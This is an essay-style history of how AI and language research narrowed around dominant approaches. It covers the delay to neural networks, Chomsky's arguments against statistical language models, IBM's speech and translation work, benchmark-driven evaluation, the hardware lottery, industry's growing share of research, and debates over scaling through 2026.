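Estimates of the delay to neural networks range from over a decade to nearly half a century, mainly because people choose different start and end points. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* says that false conclusions drawn from the theorems set the field back more than a decade. Olazaran says the controversy ended in the late 1960s and reopened about twenty years later, in the late 1980s, but he does not claim that neural networks would have succeeded in between. *The Perceptron*, an article in the university magazine IISc Connect, names scientific rivalry as a key reason the idea took nearly half a century to show its power.

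The longest figure is the least plausible. Training the 2012 network took very roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The fastest computers of 1986 did about a billion operations a second, so they would have needed about sixteen years. Nobody had 1.2 million labelled photographs then either. The same French researcher recalled LeCun saying that the winning models were exactly the same as those of the 1980s. That is an exaggeration, since Krizhevsky and Sutskever used several newer techniques, but it suggests that computing power and data accounted for most of the progress in between. Better funding for neural networks in 1970 would have done little to bring either sooner, because the chips came from the video game industry and the photographs from the internet.

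The case for a real loss is stronger for the training method, back-propagation. Twelve years passed between Werbos's thesis and the paper that made the method famous, and the mathematics it needs is much older than either. If a few more groups had worked on multilayer networks in the 1970s, someone would probably have noticed it sooner. They could have trained only small networks, because ordinary laboratory computers did not reach the speed of the best machines of 1965 until the late 1980s. A fair guess is that the theory was delayed by five to ten years and useful applications by much less, but nobody can check this without knowing what the missing researchers would have tried.

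## Generative linguistics and statistical models of language

Statistical models of language also fell out of favor and returned at about the same time as neural networks, but the researchers who used them and generative linguists ended up in separate fields. Generative linguistics, which the American linguist Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, tries to state the rules that let people produce and understand sentences they have never met before. A statistical model estimates, from a large body of text, how likely each word is to follow others. By the 1970s Chomsky's approach led in linguistics departments, and few researchers applied statistics to language. Engineers then revived statistical models, which dominated language technology by 2000, while generative linguists continued their work in universities.

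### Chomsky's argument from a meaningless sentence

In the early 1950s many American linguists classified the elements of a language by the contexts in which they occur. Noam Chomsky's teacher Zellig Harris hoped to combine this work with information theory, the mathematical theory of communication Claude Shannon published in 1948. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky proposed that a grammar should be a set of explicit rules that generates all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others. Linguists could test the rules against native speakers' judgements.

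He also argued that no count of word frequencies could do this job:

1. English speakers accept "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical, although it is nonsense, and reject "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless".
2. Probably neither string of words, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English.
3. Any statistical model must therefore rule out both strings on the same grounds.
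4. Statistical models therefore cannot tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

In *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000), the computer scientist Fernando Pereira explained that step 3 wrongly assumes a model gives zero probability to anything missing from its data. That assumption holds only if the model's probabilities are the raw frequencies. Statisticians avoid zero probabilities by smoothing, which takes a little probability from the events in the data and spreads it over the rest. I. J. Good published a smoothing method in 1953 and credited it partly to Alan Turing.

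Pereira tested Chomsky's claim with a simple model that predicts each word only from the one before it. The model sorts words into 16 hidden classes, and the probability that word *y* follows word *x* is

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | c), summed over the classes c

Nobody specifies the classes in advance. Training on newspaper text sets the probabilities to fit the text as well as possible. Even if "green ideas" never occurs in the text, "ideas" can get a reasonable probability after "green", because "green" may usually lead to a class that contains many nouns. The classes also make the model much smaller. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the class model has about 640,000 entries, while a table of all word pairs has 400 million.

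In this model, Chomsky's sentence is about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal, which is equivalent to a factor of about 21 at each of the four steps between words. Because newspapers might have quoted the sentence, Peter Norvig repeated the test in his 2011 essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, using a cruder model trained on books published from 1800 to 1954. The original was still about 10,000 times as probable as the reversal.

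In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018), the linguist Jon Sprouse and his colleagues got a ratio of only about 38 from the frequencies of three-word sequences. They concede that Chomsky's argument fails for this pair, but they still doubt that probability can be the basis of a theory of grammar. One difficulty is that longer sentences tend to be less probable. If each word of an ordinary 20-word sentence has a probability of 1 in 100, the sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. A jumble of five words at 1 in 100,000 each is far more probable, at 10⁻²⁵. A probabilistic theory must therefore correct for length and for rare words before its probabilities can be used to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Sprouse and colleagues also found that the models they tested missed phenomena that existing theories of syntax capture.

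### Nested sentences and finite memory

Chomsky had a better argument against the models of his day. English sentences can contain other sentences, as in "If S, then S" or "The man who said that S is arriving today", where S stands for any sentence. If the first S is long, a model that uses only the last few words can't use the "if" to predict the "then".

Giving the model a larger fixed memory does not help. Suppose a machine with ten internal states has to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. There are 11 possible counts from 0 to 10 opening brackets, so at least two of them, say 3 and 7, must leave the machine in the same state. It then behaves the same way in both cases, so if it correctly accepts three closing brackets after three opening ones, it also wrongly accepts three after seven. The same reasoning works for any fixed number of states.

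The proof applies to English only if people can nest sentences without limit. Kenneth Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, notes that it is hard to find more than two or three levels of nesting in real text. Norvig accepts the argument against simple word chains but says it does not apply to probabilistic models in general. Researchers can attach probabilities to the rules of a grammar, and such grammars handle nesting.

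### The new framing in linguistics departments

Pereira dates the rise of generative linguistics to the early 1960s. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Chomsky taught, started a doctoral programme in linguistics in 1961, and its graduates took posts elsewhere. The approach also spread partly because it produced new mathematics, as string theory did after 1984. Chomsky ranked types of grammar by the memory a machine needs to process them, and computer scientists adopted the ranking for programming languages.

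Chomsky's work also changed linguistics' main question. He wanted to explain how children come to know a grammar from the limited speech they hear, and he concluded that much of that knowledge must be innate. Recorded speech, previously the subject of study, became evidence about what speakers know. In the 1960s Chomsky called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion. Norvig says this criticism was invalid but influential for decades.

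Fred Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes the change from the statistical side. In 1961, as an information theory student at MIT, he attended Chomsky's lectures and thought of switching to linguistics. The linguist Charles Hockett then encouraged him to come to Cornell and help apply information theory to language. By the time Jelinek arrived in 1962, Hockett had lost interest and was composing operas.

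Generative linguists disagreed fiercely among themselves. In the late 1960s George Lakoff, James McCawley and others argued that the rules of grammar should start from meaning, and their dispute with Chomsky lasted for years. But they still agreed with him that linguists should look for rules that generate sentences.

Other critics, including linguists and psychologists such as Michael Tomasello, argued that children learn grammar through language use, relying on general learning abilities. Pereira cites the linguist Geoffrey Pullum's finding that sentences Chomsky's supporters thought children didn't encounter are fairly common.

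Pereira also criticises the theory Chomsky developed in the 1980s, in which children choose among a finite set of grammars by setting a few parameters. One parameter would determine whether speakers can leave out the subject, as Spanish speakers do in "Tengo hambre" ("[I] am hungry"). Pereira says that learning does not require a finite set, since learners can generalise from some infinite sets of grammars, and that a finite set does not guarantee learning, because searching it can take too long. Thirty yes-or-no parameters, for example, would allow about a billion grammars. Norvig adds that English speakers also drop pronouns, so a yes-or-no setting is too simple. This shows only that the parameter needs refining, but the theory would be less simple if it needed many such refinements.

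### ALPAC and Pierce's letter

In engineering, statistical work on language lost its funding for other reasons. Hirst (2013) traces machine translation to a memorandum that the mathematician Warren Weaver circulated in 1949. By the 1960s the US government was paying for much of this research. A National Academy of Sciences committee, usually called ALPAC and chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, reported on it in 1966. The report persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation.

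The committee did not want all the work to end. Church points out that it recommended basic research in computational linguistics, which other scientists would review, and practical work to help translators, which officials would judge by speed, cost and quality. The funding cut had more influence than these recommendations.

In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. Researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, he wrote, and nobody learned anything definite from them. He thought a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary, the linguist Mark Liberman says the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. Most American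 researchers either retreated to small problems, such as recognising a few isolated words from one speaker, or left the field.

Pierce was right that demonstrations proved little, and ALPAC was right that the translations were poor. But Pierce's authority made the dispute one-sided. Church says that Pierce's opponents included junior academics who were about to lose their jobs. Pierce also assumed that the science of language had to come before the engineering, which suited linguists and gave statistical engineers little reason to continue.

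### Jelinek's group at IBM

IBM could fund its own research. According to Jelinek, its managers worried that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and someone suggested speech recognition because it would need much more. The company set up a research group in 1972, and Jelinek soon took charge of it.

The group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Given a sound A, the recogniser chooses the words W that maximise

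P(A | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model supplies P(A | W), the probability that someone saying the words W would produce the sound A. The language model supplies P(W), the probability that someone would say those words. "The mail has arrived" and "the male has arrived" sound the same, so their acoustic probabilities are equal, and the recogniser chooses "mail" because the language model gives that sentence a higher probability.

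IBM first lent the group linguists, including one who promised to "just make a little grammar" but never produced it. The group then estimated each word's probability from the two words before it. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and most never occur in any collection of text, so the group smoothed its estimates. It took a weighted average of how often the word followed the previous two words, how often it followed the previous word, and how often it occurred overall. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a sequence has never occurred, but its last word follows the previous one once in 1,000 times and makes up one word in 10,000 overall, the estimate is 0 + 0.0003 + 0.00001, or 0.00031. The recogniser can therefore still choose a phrase that never occurred in its training text.

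ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, ran its own six-year speech programme from 1971, in which most systems used handwritten rules. ARPA declared the programme a success because it met its goals. Jelinek thought the best system was Dragon, a statistical one built by two graduate students, James and Janet Baker, whom IBM later hired. The ARPA and IBM programmes used different tasks, so their results were hard to compare.

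Jelinek's group therefore devised a measure of difficulty called perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a recogniser must choose among. Perplexity uses the same formula as the entropy-based alternative to the effective number of approaches. IBM's early task had a perplexity of 7 and ARPA's had a perplexity of 2, so ARPA had met its goals on an easier problem. Jelinek was a competitor, but other researchers could check the calculation.

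In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound and an English one in place of the words. To learn which English words go with which French ones, the model needed the same text in both languages, so the group used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were published in both.

The group submitted its first results to COLING, a leading conference in computational linguistics. In March 1988 an anonymous reviewer wrote that by 1950 everyone had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Jelinek calls this a rejection, but Church's references list a paper by the group on statistical translation in that year's COLING proceedings. The review seems to have delayed the work very little, and IBM did not depend on such reviewers for funding.

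### Common tasks and shared data

Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA (formerly ARPA) in 1986. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that he restarted funding by emphasising evaluation, and that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. Every research group received the same training data, and software scored them all on the same test data. Liberman calls this the common task method. Some researchers complained that the frequent tests felt like being back in kindergarten.

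The method addressed Pierce's complaint about demonstrations. A small group could now show that its idea worked without having to build a whole product, and officials could point to a falling error rate each year even when there was nothing to sell. Jelinek helped spread the data. In 1987 he urged DARPA to create a national collection of text, which led to the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. In 1989 IBM gave its Canadian parliamentary text to other researchers.

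A shared score can also favour one approach. Suppose that in 95 of every 100 test cases a verb stands close to its subject, and in the other 5 it is far away. A model that uses only nearby words gets 96 per cent of the close cases right and half of the distant ones right by chance, for a total of 93.7. A grammar gets 90 per cent of each kind right, because its rules do not cover everything people write. The nearby-word model ranks first even though its results on the distant cases are no better than chance. Similarly, Church reports that in practice attempts to capture unusual long-distance links usually broke more cases than they fixed.

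This ranking is reasonable for someone who needs a working product but poor for someone who wants to know how speakers handle the distant cases. Pierce disliked test scores of this kind because a recogniser that does well on one set of data can do much worse when conditions change. Benchmarks later became the dominant standard across AI.

### The shift in published papers

Two independent surveys of papers at meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), by Bob Moore and Jelinek, show a steep rise in statistical work. According to *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021), very few papers at ACL conferences were statistical in 1990, and very few were non-statistical ten years later. If "very few" means one paper in ten, the effective number of approaches was 1.2 in both years, so this measure does not show that the dominant approach changed.

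In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, David Hall, Jurafsky and Manning used a program that groups words which tend to occur together in papers, and measured how common each group was from 1978 to 2006. They found that probabilistic methods began to rise in 1988, the year of IBM's COLING paper and an early statistical paper by Church, and that research on meaning and understanding fell sharply from 1978 to 2001. But the main conferences covered a broader range of topics over time, so a field can concentrate on one method while it spreads to more subjects.

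Many researchers changed their minds, so the shift did not have to wait for older scientists to retire. Moore recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that when he heard Jelinek speak in 1984, he was sure Jelinek's statistical approach could not be useful. He changed his mind after meeting Jelinek often at DARPA and ACL events from about 1989. Norvig switched to statistical methods after about 14 years of trying to make logical rules work, and saw nobody switch in the other direction. Church also opposed statistical methods at first. As an MIT student in the late 1970s, he scorned Liberman's suggestion that he add probabilities to his grammar, and quoted a professor's view that anyone who needs to count higher than one has made a mistake.

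These conversions are evidence that statistical methods were better at the tasks, but the tasks had also changed. Church says that he and his allies chose simpler problems they could solve, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, because large collections of text had become available and AI funding had collapsed in the late 1980s.

### What counts as success

At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky said that work on statistical models had produced some successes and many failures, and that its notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data", was new in the history of science. For him, a theory of language should explain what speakers know and how they come to know it. A model may predict text well in a way unrelated to what speakers know.

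Norvig, then at Google, replied that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He added that language itself involves probability, because listeners have to guess what a speaker most likely meant and some sentences are neither clearly grammatical nor clearly ungrammatical. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet someone has written "It quaked her bowels". A probabilistic grammar can treat that use as rare, but a yes-or-no grammar must either forbid it or allow many other sentences that speakers would reject.

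He is less convincing when he compares revenue. He estimates that technology derived from Shannon's theory earns trillions of dollars a year, and technology from Chomsky's less than a billion. This comparison shows which theory is more useful to industry, but it is weak evidence about how people know a language.

One of Norvig's own examples supports Chomsky's case. If *n* judges on the US Supreme Court all shake hands with each other, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table listing the answers for zero to nine judges is just as accurate for the present court. But if Congress added a tenth judge, the formula would give 45 and the table would have no answer. Norvig uses the example to show that people can prefer one form of a theory for reasons other than accuracy. Chomsky could reply that linguists want the formula. A smoothed model is better than the table because it predicts new cases,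 but a reader may still be unable to tell why it makes those predictions.

Linguists were divided over this. In Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, Liberman says he shares Norvig's reaction on the whole. Yorick Wilks (1994), who worked on machine translation, had already called the published debate "silly", because anyone who builds a translator must both care whether it works and make assumptions about language.

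### Church's warning

Church had helped start the statistical revival, and wrote that he and his allies had only wanted "a seat at the table". Instead there was "no longer much room for anything else". Textbooks gave little space to the objections of Pierce, Chomsky and Minsky, and students could finish a doctorate without learning basic findings about the world's languages. He thought the easy gains would run out, and the next generation would need the knowledge its teachers had dropped.

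Church suggested that the field swings between rules and statistics every twenty years or so, and wondered whether the 2010s would bring rules back. He admitted that he had drawn the swing to make a point and had not fitted it to data. Neural networks became dominant instead. Church and Liberman wrote that by 2021 nearly all papers at the leading conferences used machine learning. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, warn that chasing top scores leaves less room for collaboration with other disciplines.

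### Language models as evidence about linguistics

Large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, reopened the dispute because they write fluent, grammatical sentences. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the models show Chomsky's approach is wrong. He said they learn complex grammar from text without built-in grammatical rules, so nobody can still claim that such learning is impossible. He added that they succeed by using probability and by learning grammar and meaning together, which generative linguists had thought a mistake.

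Piantadosi's critics replied that the models are trained on far more language than a child hears, so their success does not show that a child could learn in the same way. Others repeated Chomsky's objection to earlier models, that imitating speakers' behaviour does not explain it. Piantadosi's argument is strong against the claim that no general learner could acquire grammar from text. It is weaker against the claim that children are born with something specific to language, because people might have such an ability even if machines can learn grammar without it.

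Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed in 2023 that language models learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as languages that humans can learn, and therefore reveal nothing about what makes human language special. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small language models on English and on altered versions of it, such as versions with shuffled words or with rules that depend on counting words. The models had more difficulty learning the altered versions.

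In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the test with more languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases the model learned the altered language as easily as the real one, which supports Chomsky's side. Both tests used small models of an older design, so the results may not hold for larger ones. Even if a model did learn real languages more easily, that would show only that it shares some human preferences, not where people get them.

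Some researchers see no need to choose between the two approaches. *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (2024) argues that they are compatible, and credits Chomsky with founding the formal theory behind early rule-based models of language. In 2025 the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald similarly argued that language models can help linguists test theories but do not replace them.

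### Separate institutions and separate standards

Neither approach could eliminate the other because they were based in different institutions. IBM paid Jelinek's group from its own budget, so linguists who thought the work worthless could not stop it. Linguistics departments could keep studying how children learn grammar after engineers had stopped using linguists' theories. Widrow's rule for training neural networks survived in telephone engineering for a similar reason.

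The separation also left mistakes uncorrected. A smoothing method was available in 1953 and IBM was using smoothing by about 1980, but Pereira's calculation appeared 43 years after *Syntactic Structures*. The people who could have done the calculation earlier had little reason to, since refuting a linguist would not improve a speech recogniser. Few linguists had the statistical training to notice the error.

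In the 1990s, the study of language had at least two well-supported approaches, but each field was close to having only one, and a student in either could finish a degree without seriously learning the other field's approach. The existence of both approaches therefore led to little of the mutual testing that Oriti wants from competing theories.

Common tasks could not provide that testing either, because they rank only the methods of people who accept the task. DARPA's scores showed which system transcribed speech best, but linguists had never claimed that their theories would lead to better transcription. The experiments on altered languages are more useful because they use the statistical side's tools to test a prediction made by Chomsky's side, though researchers still have to agree on which of the altered languages a child could not learn.

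## Deep learning and scaling as the dominant approach in AI

In the 1990s and 2000s, the common task method spread from speech recognition to the rest of AI. After 2012, deep learning came to dominate the benchmark rankings. The field then turned to scaling, which means improving models mainly by using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Koch and Peterson argue that ranking by benchmark helped turn AI into a monoculture.

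### From debate over theory to a single score

Koch and Peterson drew on archives and 45 interviews with academics, company researchers and government officials. They distinguish two ways of judging research. In "organic" evaluation, scientists weigh several virtues at once, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power, and agreement grows slowly through peer review and citation. In "formal" evaluation, a central body sets a task and ranks the results by a single number.

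"From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture" (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that symbolic AI never had effective organic evaluation, such as peer review or theoretical consensus, and that its leading schools had no agreed way to settle their differences. DARPA then imposed formal evaluation through common tasks, in which competing systems were scored on the same data with the same metrics.

Judging methods by a single score did not make the field uniform at first. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all stayed competitive through the 1990s and 2000s, because data and computers were too limited for any of them to perform much better than the rest. Researchers also valued methods that could learn from little data, and their papers often included a "learning curve", which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Tables of final scores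 have since largely replaced learning curves.

Large datasets and fast chips then ended this balance. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had 60 million parameters, while Yann LeCun's similar network of 1989 had 10,000. Other methods gained less from extra data and computing power. Enlarging or adjusting the best existing network became the safest way to publish a top score, and companies liked the predictable returns. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's paper, stresses that benchmarking and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks are good at, and the networks are so opaque that researchers find it hard to judge them in any other way.

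Koch and Peterson also searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues, published from 1993 to 2018, for keywords linked to five approaches. The number of deep learning papers rose steeply from 2013, while the publication rate for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share fell.

These figures are good evidence that deep learning became dominant, but weaker evidence that it did so at the expense of other approaches. People kept publishing on the older methods at about the same rate, and some of the newcomers might never have entered AI without deep learning. Benchmarks can't be the whole cause of the shift, since they coexisted with several rival methods for 25 years. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats the argument about monoculture but takes it from Koch and Peterson, so it adds little independent support.

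Benchmarks also have defenders. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the main objections, including that benchmarks favor large companies, but says that benchmarks have undeniably driven progress, and Koch and Peterson largely agree.

### Ideas that need time

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) worry that benchmarks miss ideas that turn out to be useful for something other than their original purpose, though they do not call benchmarking a mistake. Such ideas have to survive a period in which they score badly. Biologists call this kind of reuse exaptation. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. The paper, *Position*, was presented at the machine learning conference ICML, and its twelve authors include Peter Norvig, who defended statistical models of language against Chomsky.

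Machine translation is one example. Researchers had proposed neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014, when better computers and training methods made neural ones competitive. A new method has to match the benchmark scores of rivals that have had years of tuning, often in its first paper. This may have delayed the switch to neural translation, but the same benchmarks may have sped it up later by showing researchers that neural systems had become better.

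Another example is "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014), which introduced a method in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim to produce better images than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, which suggests that reviewers could still recognise a good idea without the best results.

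Lotfi and colleagues propose keeping benchmarks but adding other kinds of evaluation, protected venues for work that cannot be compared by benchmark scores, and longer-term funding. Their proposal resembles Smolin's for physics and has the same problem, because someone has to choose which low-scoring ideas to protect.

### Chips that suit some ideas

An idea can also win because it suits the available computers, an effect Hooker (2020) named the "hardware lottery". Ordinary processors handle complicated instructions well but lose time moving data to and from memory. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), designed for video games and animation, can do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with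 two processor cores and four GPUs.

GPUs suited neural networks by luck, but once networks had paying customers, companies designed chips for them, which made networks cheaper still. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, according to Hooker, so manufacturers prefer methods that will still be in use when it is ready, which is a form of lock-in.

Hooker's main recent example is capsule networks, which researchers proposed in 2017 to help computers recognise objects from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and similar chips. Hooker does not claim that they would have succeeded on different hardware, and she admits that such outcomes are hard to know. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that concentrating on what existing chips do well brings quick progress but may delay something better. It suggests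 that text diffusion, an alternative way of generating text, may be held back in this way.

People who regard scaling as a sensible choice can answer that running well on cheap hardware is a real merit, and it is for an engineer who needs a working system this year. But it is a poor guide for deciding which methods to fund over the next twenty years, because it partly reflects what hardware earlier engineers decided to build.

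### Companies' computing power, researchers and topics

Scaling moved power from governments and universities to companies. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of new AI doctorates went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

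Companies' influence on research topics is harder to measure. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software to sort AI papers from a large public archive into several hundred topics. Papers with company authors were concentrated in language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising and computing hardware, while university papers more often covered health, ethics and law.

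Klinger and colleagues compared 1,000 randomly chosen papers with company authors to 1,000 without, and repeated this 30 times with new samples. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They then compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how many papers each published. Companies' research was usually narrower, but the difference was statistically significant in only 5 of 18 versions of the analysis. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Size and prestige may therefore narrow research as much as corporate status does.

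Publications also understate companies' role, because companies do not publish all their work. According to Koch and Peterson, OpenAI stopped releasing full details of its models as it began to sell them. Universities could study the Llama models that Meta released in 2023, but training the largest Llama 2 model from scratch would have cost $1 million to $2 million, more than most academic groups can afford.

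### How far AI research has narrowed

Klinger and colleagues examined whether AI research has narrowed, using data to August 2020, and found mixed evidence. On measures that account for how evenly papers are spread over topics, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, though some of their checks showed a later decline. Lotfi and colleagues cite this work as showing a focus on narrower themes, which is a stronger claim than the main result supports.

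Computer science as a whole has become more uniform. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines and measured how much vocabulary pairs of papers shared. Computer science papers grew more alike at a nearly constant rate from 2015, long before language models were widely available, while the similarity between papers in physics and mathematics hardly changed. The researchers attribute the trend in computer science to deep learning and generative AI.

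Part of the apparent convergence in computer science papers may come from style. Biomedical papers also seemed to converge until Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, such as licensing statements. They made no such correction for computer science, where the share of papers following one seven-section template rose from 1 to 19 per cent over the period. The two sets of results can also both be right, because computer science would become more uniform if AI took up more of it, even if AI itself stayed as varied as before.

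Attention in AI research can move quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year mentioned language models, less than 4 per cent of that year's total. In 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 papers did, or 19 per cent. Counting only papers with the exact label "large language models" lowers the 2025 share to 7 per cent. Another 11 per cent concerned diffusion models, which mostly generate images.

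No single subject has a majority of papers, but the field looks far more concentrated by method, because most work on language models, diffusion models and graph neural networks uses deep learning. Work within the leading subject also varies. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers, finds that attention has moved from model size towards safety, agents and systems that combine text with images. String theorists also worked on many different questions while sharing one approach.

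The clearest evidence that AI research has narrowed concerns its datasets. Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster studied tens of thousands of papers from about 130 research communities, each working on one task. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch says that communities had been concentrating on fewer datasets since 2015 and often borrowed them from other tasks. About 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use. A dataset partly defines the research question, so those institutions influence what everyone else studies. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks similarly shape the direction of research, as well as recognition and authority. Koch stresses that his team did not test whether the concentration had distorted progress.

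### The case for computation and the case against scaling

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made the best-known case for relying on computation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, made progress for a while, and then lost to general methods that used more computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommended search and learning, two methods that keep improving with more computation.

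Like Duff's list of theories that experiments eventually confirmed, Sutton's examples are all successes. They show that methods relying on computation have often won, but not that they always will, or that today's language models are the right way to use computation. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that these models rely heavily on text written by people, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

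The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning needed too much data, was opaque and failed on cases unlike its training examples. He recommended combining it with symbolic methods, and in 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. LeCun objects to language models in particular. He thinks a system trained to predict text does not learn enough about the physical world to plan well, and he has founded a company to pursue an alternative. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

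In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, about 76 per cent of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever people's minds can do. Respondents chose to take part, and people whose own methods do not depend on scale have an interest in doubting it. But company researchers who believe in scaling have at least as much at stake.

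### Results up to late 2026

Three measures help test these claims. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the software engineer François Chollet introduced in 2019, test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one number. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

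The figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (both 2026), Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (both 2026).

| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5 per cent (best model, March 2026) | 62.7 per cent (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
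| Epoch index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |

These results are strong evidence against predictions that progress would soon stall. The Epoch index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, and by about 25 points in the next 21 months. Hooker pointed out in 2020 that nearly doubling the size of one vision model had raised its accuracy only from 78.8 to 80 per cent. Chollet told Koch and Peterson that the field had been in "diminishing returns territory for years". Both may have been right about the methods of the time, but the field's total effort kept producing gains.

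These results do not settle whether LeCun and the AAAI majority are wrong, because their claims were about general intelligence, which has no agreed test. According to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026), Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that it is. All three measures also rely on tasks that people can score, and a benchmark-driven field should be best at those. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its measure can no longer show how fast the best models are improving.

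### Progress from changes other than size

The design and training of neural networks changed along with their scale. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a design that lets a model relate every word in a passage to every other word. Doubling the passage's length roughly quadruples the computation, but the transformer suits parallel chips and learns well from huge amounts of text. Training networks to predict the next word also removed the need for people to label the data.

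In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Better methods alone therefore cut the computation needed by a factor of about 2.8 a year. They concluded that growth in computation had contributed even more to progress. The two contributions are hard to separate, because researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which new methods work.

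Since late 2024 much of the improvement has come from training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, which also takes more computation per answer. Early language models did very badly on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, even as they grew enormously. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. Chollet thought that making GPT-4 bigger could not have produced o3's result.

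The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard set-up that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for every company's models. Without any change in size, it scored 99.9 per cent on the same day when run with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

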